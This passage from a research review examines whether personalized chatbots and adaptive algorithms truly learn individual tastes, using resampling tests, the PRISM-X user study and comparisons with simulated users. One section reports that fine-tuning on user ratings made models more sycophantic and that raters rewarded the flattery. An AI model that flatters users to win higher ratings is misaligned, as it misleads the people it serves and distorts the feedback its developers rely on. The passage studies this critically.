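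In live use, a learning algorithm's own random decisions can also look like personalization. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Did we personalize?*, using data from 91 people in the HeartSteps trial. The algorithm learned about each person separately. It repeatedly forecast whether an activity suggestion would increase that person's steps, and was more likely to send one when the forecast was favourable. For some people, the forecasts favoured sending for nearly the whole trial. The algorithm may have learned what worked for them, or the pattern may have been luck, since successive forecasts share most of their data and an early chance result can affect later ones.

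Ghosh and colleagues separated the two explanations by resampling:

1. They fitted a model of each person's step counts, including the effect of a suggestion.
2. They set that effect to zero and kept the rest, including the errors the model had left unexplained.
3. They reran the learning algorithm on these artificial histories 500 times, with fresh random decisions about when to send.
4. They counted how many people appeared to have a personalized policy in each rerun.

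The test counted people for whom the forecasts favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time. In the real data, 18 of the 63 people with enough usable data met this standard. Suggestions had no effect in any of the reruns, yet about 20% of the reruns produced a more extreme count, so a count of 18 is weak evidence of personalization.

The direction of the forecasts was more convincing. They favoured sending for 17 of the 18 people and not sending for one. In every rerun, they favoured sending for fewer than 17 people and not sending for more than one. For 13 of the 18, the person's own reruns were rarely as extreme as the real data. Chance could explain the results for the other five.

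The team ran similar checks on whether the algorithm had learned to treat people differently according to their situation. It appeared to respond to how variable recent step counts were for 39 of 60 people, and no rerun came close to that number. It appeared to respond to how much people had used the app for only four of 43, fewer than in the reruns.

These tests show that the algorithm learned something, but not that people differ. Ghosh and colleagues compared the real data with what they would expect if suggestions did nothing. The data would also differ from that if suggestions helped everyone equally. The 17 people whose forecasts all favoured sending may share the same benefit. Most of the 39 also responded in the same direction, with suggestions working better when their step counts were steadier.

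To test the individual part, the developer should give everyone in the reruns the population's average effect instead of zero, then check whether the fitted effects vary more between people in the real data than in the reruns. A chatbot developer could do the same by generating artificial choices from the shared score alone and refitting the user parts to them. Both tests assume that the fitted model is correct, which Ghosh and colleagues list among their limitations.

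### How far the shared part is shared

Eldagla and colleagues also tested the shared part by dividing 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitting a shared direction to each. The first half's direction correctly predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. The shared part therefore depended little on which users were included.

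The shared direction depended on the dataset. When fitted to PRISM, it predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, where different people judged different answers. This was lower than the pretrained model's 63.6%.

Naming the shared direction proved unreliable. The team had a language model write contrasting examples to locate eleven concepts, such as confidence and helpfulness, in the embedding. Seven of them matched the shared direction better than chance. But when a second model wrote examples for six of the concepts, their directions changed, and the one for repetition partly reversed. A developer's finding that users value a named quality may therefore partly reflect which model wrote the examples.

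### Asking the people concerned

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts choices people have already made. To find out whether people prefer the resulting chatbot, Kirk and colleagues had the 530 returning PRISM participants compare four models without knowing which was which. The models were all built on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, except for some of the prompted versions.

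Participants wrote an opening prompt, chose the best of four answers, talked to all four models, and then ranked and rated them. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing that was not in the original study. They also said how much they would hypothetically pay per week for each model.

| Model | Chosen after one answer | Rating, compared with original model | Weekly payment, compared with original model |
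|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Fine-tuned with a user part as well | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Pooled fine-tuning achieved about three quarters of the total improvement in ratings, and the user part added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The user part's effect was statistically significant for ratings, narrowly missed significance for first choices after correction for multiple tests, and was far from significant for the final rankings.

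Much of the difference between the models came from the length of their answers. First answers averaged 306 characters for the original model, 262 for the prompted model and 355 for the fine-tuned models. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, length alone would raise a fine-tuned model's odds by 25% and lower the prompted model's by 18%, relative to the original model. The actual odds were 31% higher for pooled fine-tuning, 46% higher for fine-tuning with a user part, and 20% lower for prompting. The model with a user part kept a significant advantage over the original after the team adjusted for length, which is some evidence that the user part captured more than a general preference for longer answers.

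The poor result for prompting applies to small open models with simple prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

Participants also judged which model seemed to know their preferences. The models came out in the same order as they did for liking. The prompted model was last even though it had a description of the user, and the pooled model was second without one. People apparently take a good answer as a sign of personalization, so a developer can't test the individual part by asking users whether a chatbot feels personal.

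Participants' behaviour was also a poor guide to their stated preferences. The model they approached first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. A system that learns from such behaviour in live use would need far more data than one that learns from stated preferences.

### What fine-tuning rewarded in everyone

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic. An AI judge scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher than the others on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend instead of a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with both traits. Controlling for length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

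Multiplying the two sycophancy figures gives a gain of about 1.1 rating points, close to the 1.5-point gain from all the individual data. This is only an association, since participants might have liked those conversations for other reasons. Still, a small gain in ratings can come as easily from flattery as from understanding the user better. Switching off the user part would not remove the sycophancy, because pooled and personalized fine-tuning both raised it.

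### Why simulated users can't settle the question

Researchers often test personalization on language models that play users. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. Averaged over everyone, its preferences were close to the real ones. For individuals, it did much worse:

| Who predicts a participant's favourite of four models | Correct |
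|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o after holding its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 69% |

A test of personalization has to get individual tastes right. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it reversed the order of the top two models, preferring pooled fine-tuning to the version with a user-specific part.

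GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which models appeared. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users also had less varied conversations and avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and immigration.

Sycophancy also followed a different pattern with simulated users. In human conversations, a more sycophantic user tended to get a more sycophantic reply, and vice versa. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. A feedback loop that escalates with real people could therefore look stable in simulation. Newer simulators may do better than GPT-4o prompted with a written profile, but a developer would need to check them against individual people, because a simulator can match the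 average user without matching individuals.

### Why the measured gains are small

The gains may be small because people's tastes hardly differ in these tasks. This seems unlikely for Community Alignment, where raters saw deliberately contrasting answers and often disagreed. But noise can also cause disagreement, and neither dataset measures noise well enough to rule that out. Suppose raters shown the same pair again would repeat only 60% of their choices. If all pairs were equally uncertain, no model could predict more than about 72% of choices. If a shared score already predicted 67%, the individual part could add at most about five percentage points.

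A shortage of data is a plausible explanation for why deviations didn't help on PRISM, where Eldagla and colleagues had roughly a tenth as much data per user as on Community Alignment. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, where deviations didn't help even users with more than 250 comparisons. More data per person might still reveal tastes too weak to affect many choices, but those tastes would also matter less to the user.

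The representation may be the problem instead. Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings from one reward model trained to score general quality. That training does little to make the model keep details that please one person and annoy another. Kirk and colleagues trained the language model together with its user embeddings, which avoids this limit, and found a small positive effect. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this effect to the training method, but the comparison is a reason to repeat the Reward Basis Decomposition tests with other models.

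Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, that prompts already reveal the user. A pooled model can learn to give short answers to requests for one-line commands without knowing who is asking. If users return to the same subjects, pooled training already personalizes to some extent, and an explicit user part has less to add. The developer can check this by giving many users the same prompts. If the explanation is right, the user part should help more on these than on prompts people write themselves.

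The Community Alignment result is evidence mainly against large, stable differences that a linear score can capture. Either noisy raters or an embedding that lacks the right features could explain it. Repeated judgements would test the first explanation, and planting preferences in the text would test the second.

### Why other studies found larger gains

Two experiments with real users look much more encouraging. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on artificial users to adapt to a new person from a few example choices. They tested it on 50 people with 11 questions. Participants preferred its answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues had found a 67% preference for their personalized answers over GPT-4o's.

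Neither experiment compared personalized answers with answers tailored to the average user, so neither shows how much of any gain came from the individual part. Singh and colleagues made that comparison with simulated users. Training on pooled preferences from all users beat the original model 72.4% of the time, and Singh and colleagues' method beat it 82.6% of the time. Pooled training therefore achieved about two thirds of that method's gain over 50%, close to the three quarters it achieved in PRISM-X.

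Shenfeld and colleagues' procedure may have given the personalized answers another advantage. They asked GPT-4o to revise its first answer in many styles and picked the revision that best fitted the user, but they left the standard answer unrevised. Some participants nearly always preferred the personalized version, and others were close to indifferent. Comparing the personalized version with a revision picked for a randomly chosen stranger would have separated the benefit of knowing the user from the benefit of revising.

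Some of the larger gain may still be real. In both experiments, the researchers set the questions, so participants' prompts couldn't reveal who they were. Singh and colleagues asked about topics like hobbies and travel, where people have obvious reasons to want different answers. Both experiments also tested people just after learning their preferences, whereas PRISM-X relied on ratings from two years earlier. A short gap avoids outdated preferences, but it also makes it easier to mistake a passing mood for a lasting preference.

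In PRISM-X, the model with a user part would have won about 53% of first choices against the pooled model alone. Detecting so small an advantage reliably takes about 2,500 independent judgements. Shenfeld and colleagues collected 420 test judgements and Singh and colleagues about 550, too few even with the right comparison. The most useful experiment would show people answers based on their own part, a stranger's part and the shared part alone, for both set prompts and their own.

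### Better ratings without better choices

The absence of a gain on Community Alignment is compatible with the PEBS result on PRISM. PEBS predicted ratings better by calibrating each rater, but this mostly corrected for harsh and lenient raters, which leaves the order of two answers unchanged.

Such a calibration could pass the first two tests in this section, because switching it off or giving a harsh rater the calibration of a lenient one would make predicted ratings worse. The individual part would be real, but it would only capture a user's scoring habits. To show a difference in taste, the developer has to run the same tests on predictions of which answer each user chooses.
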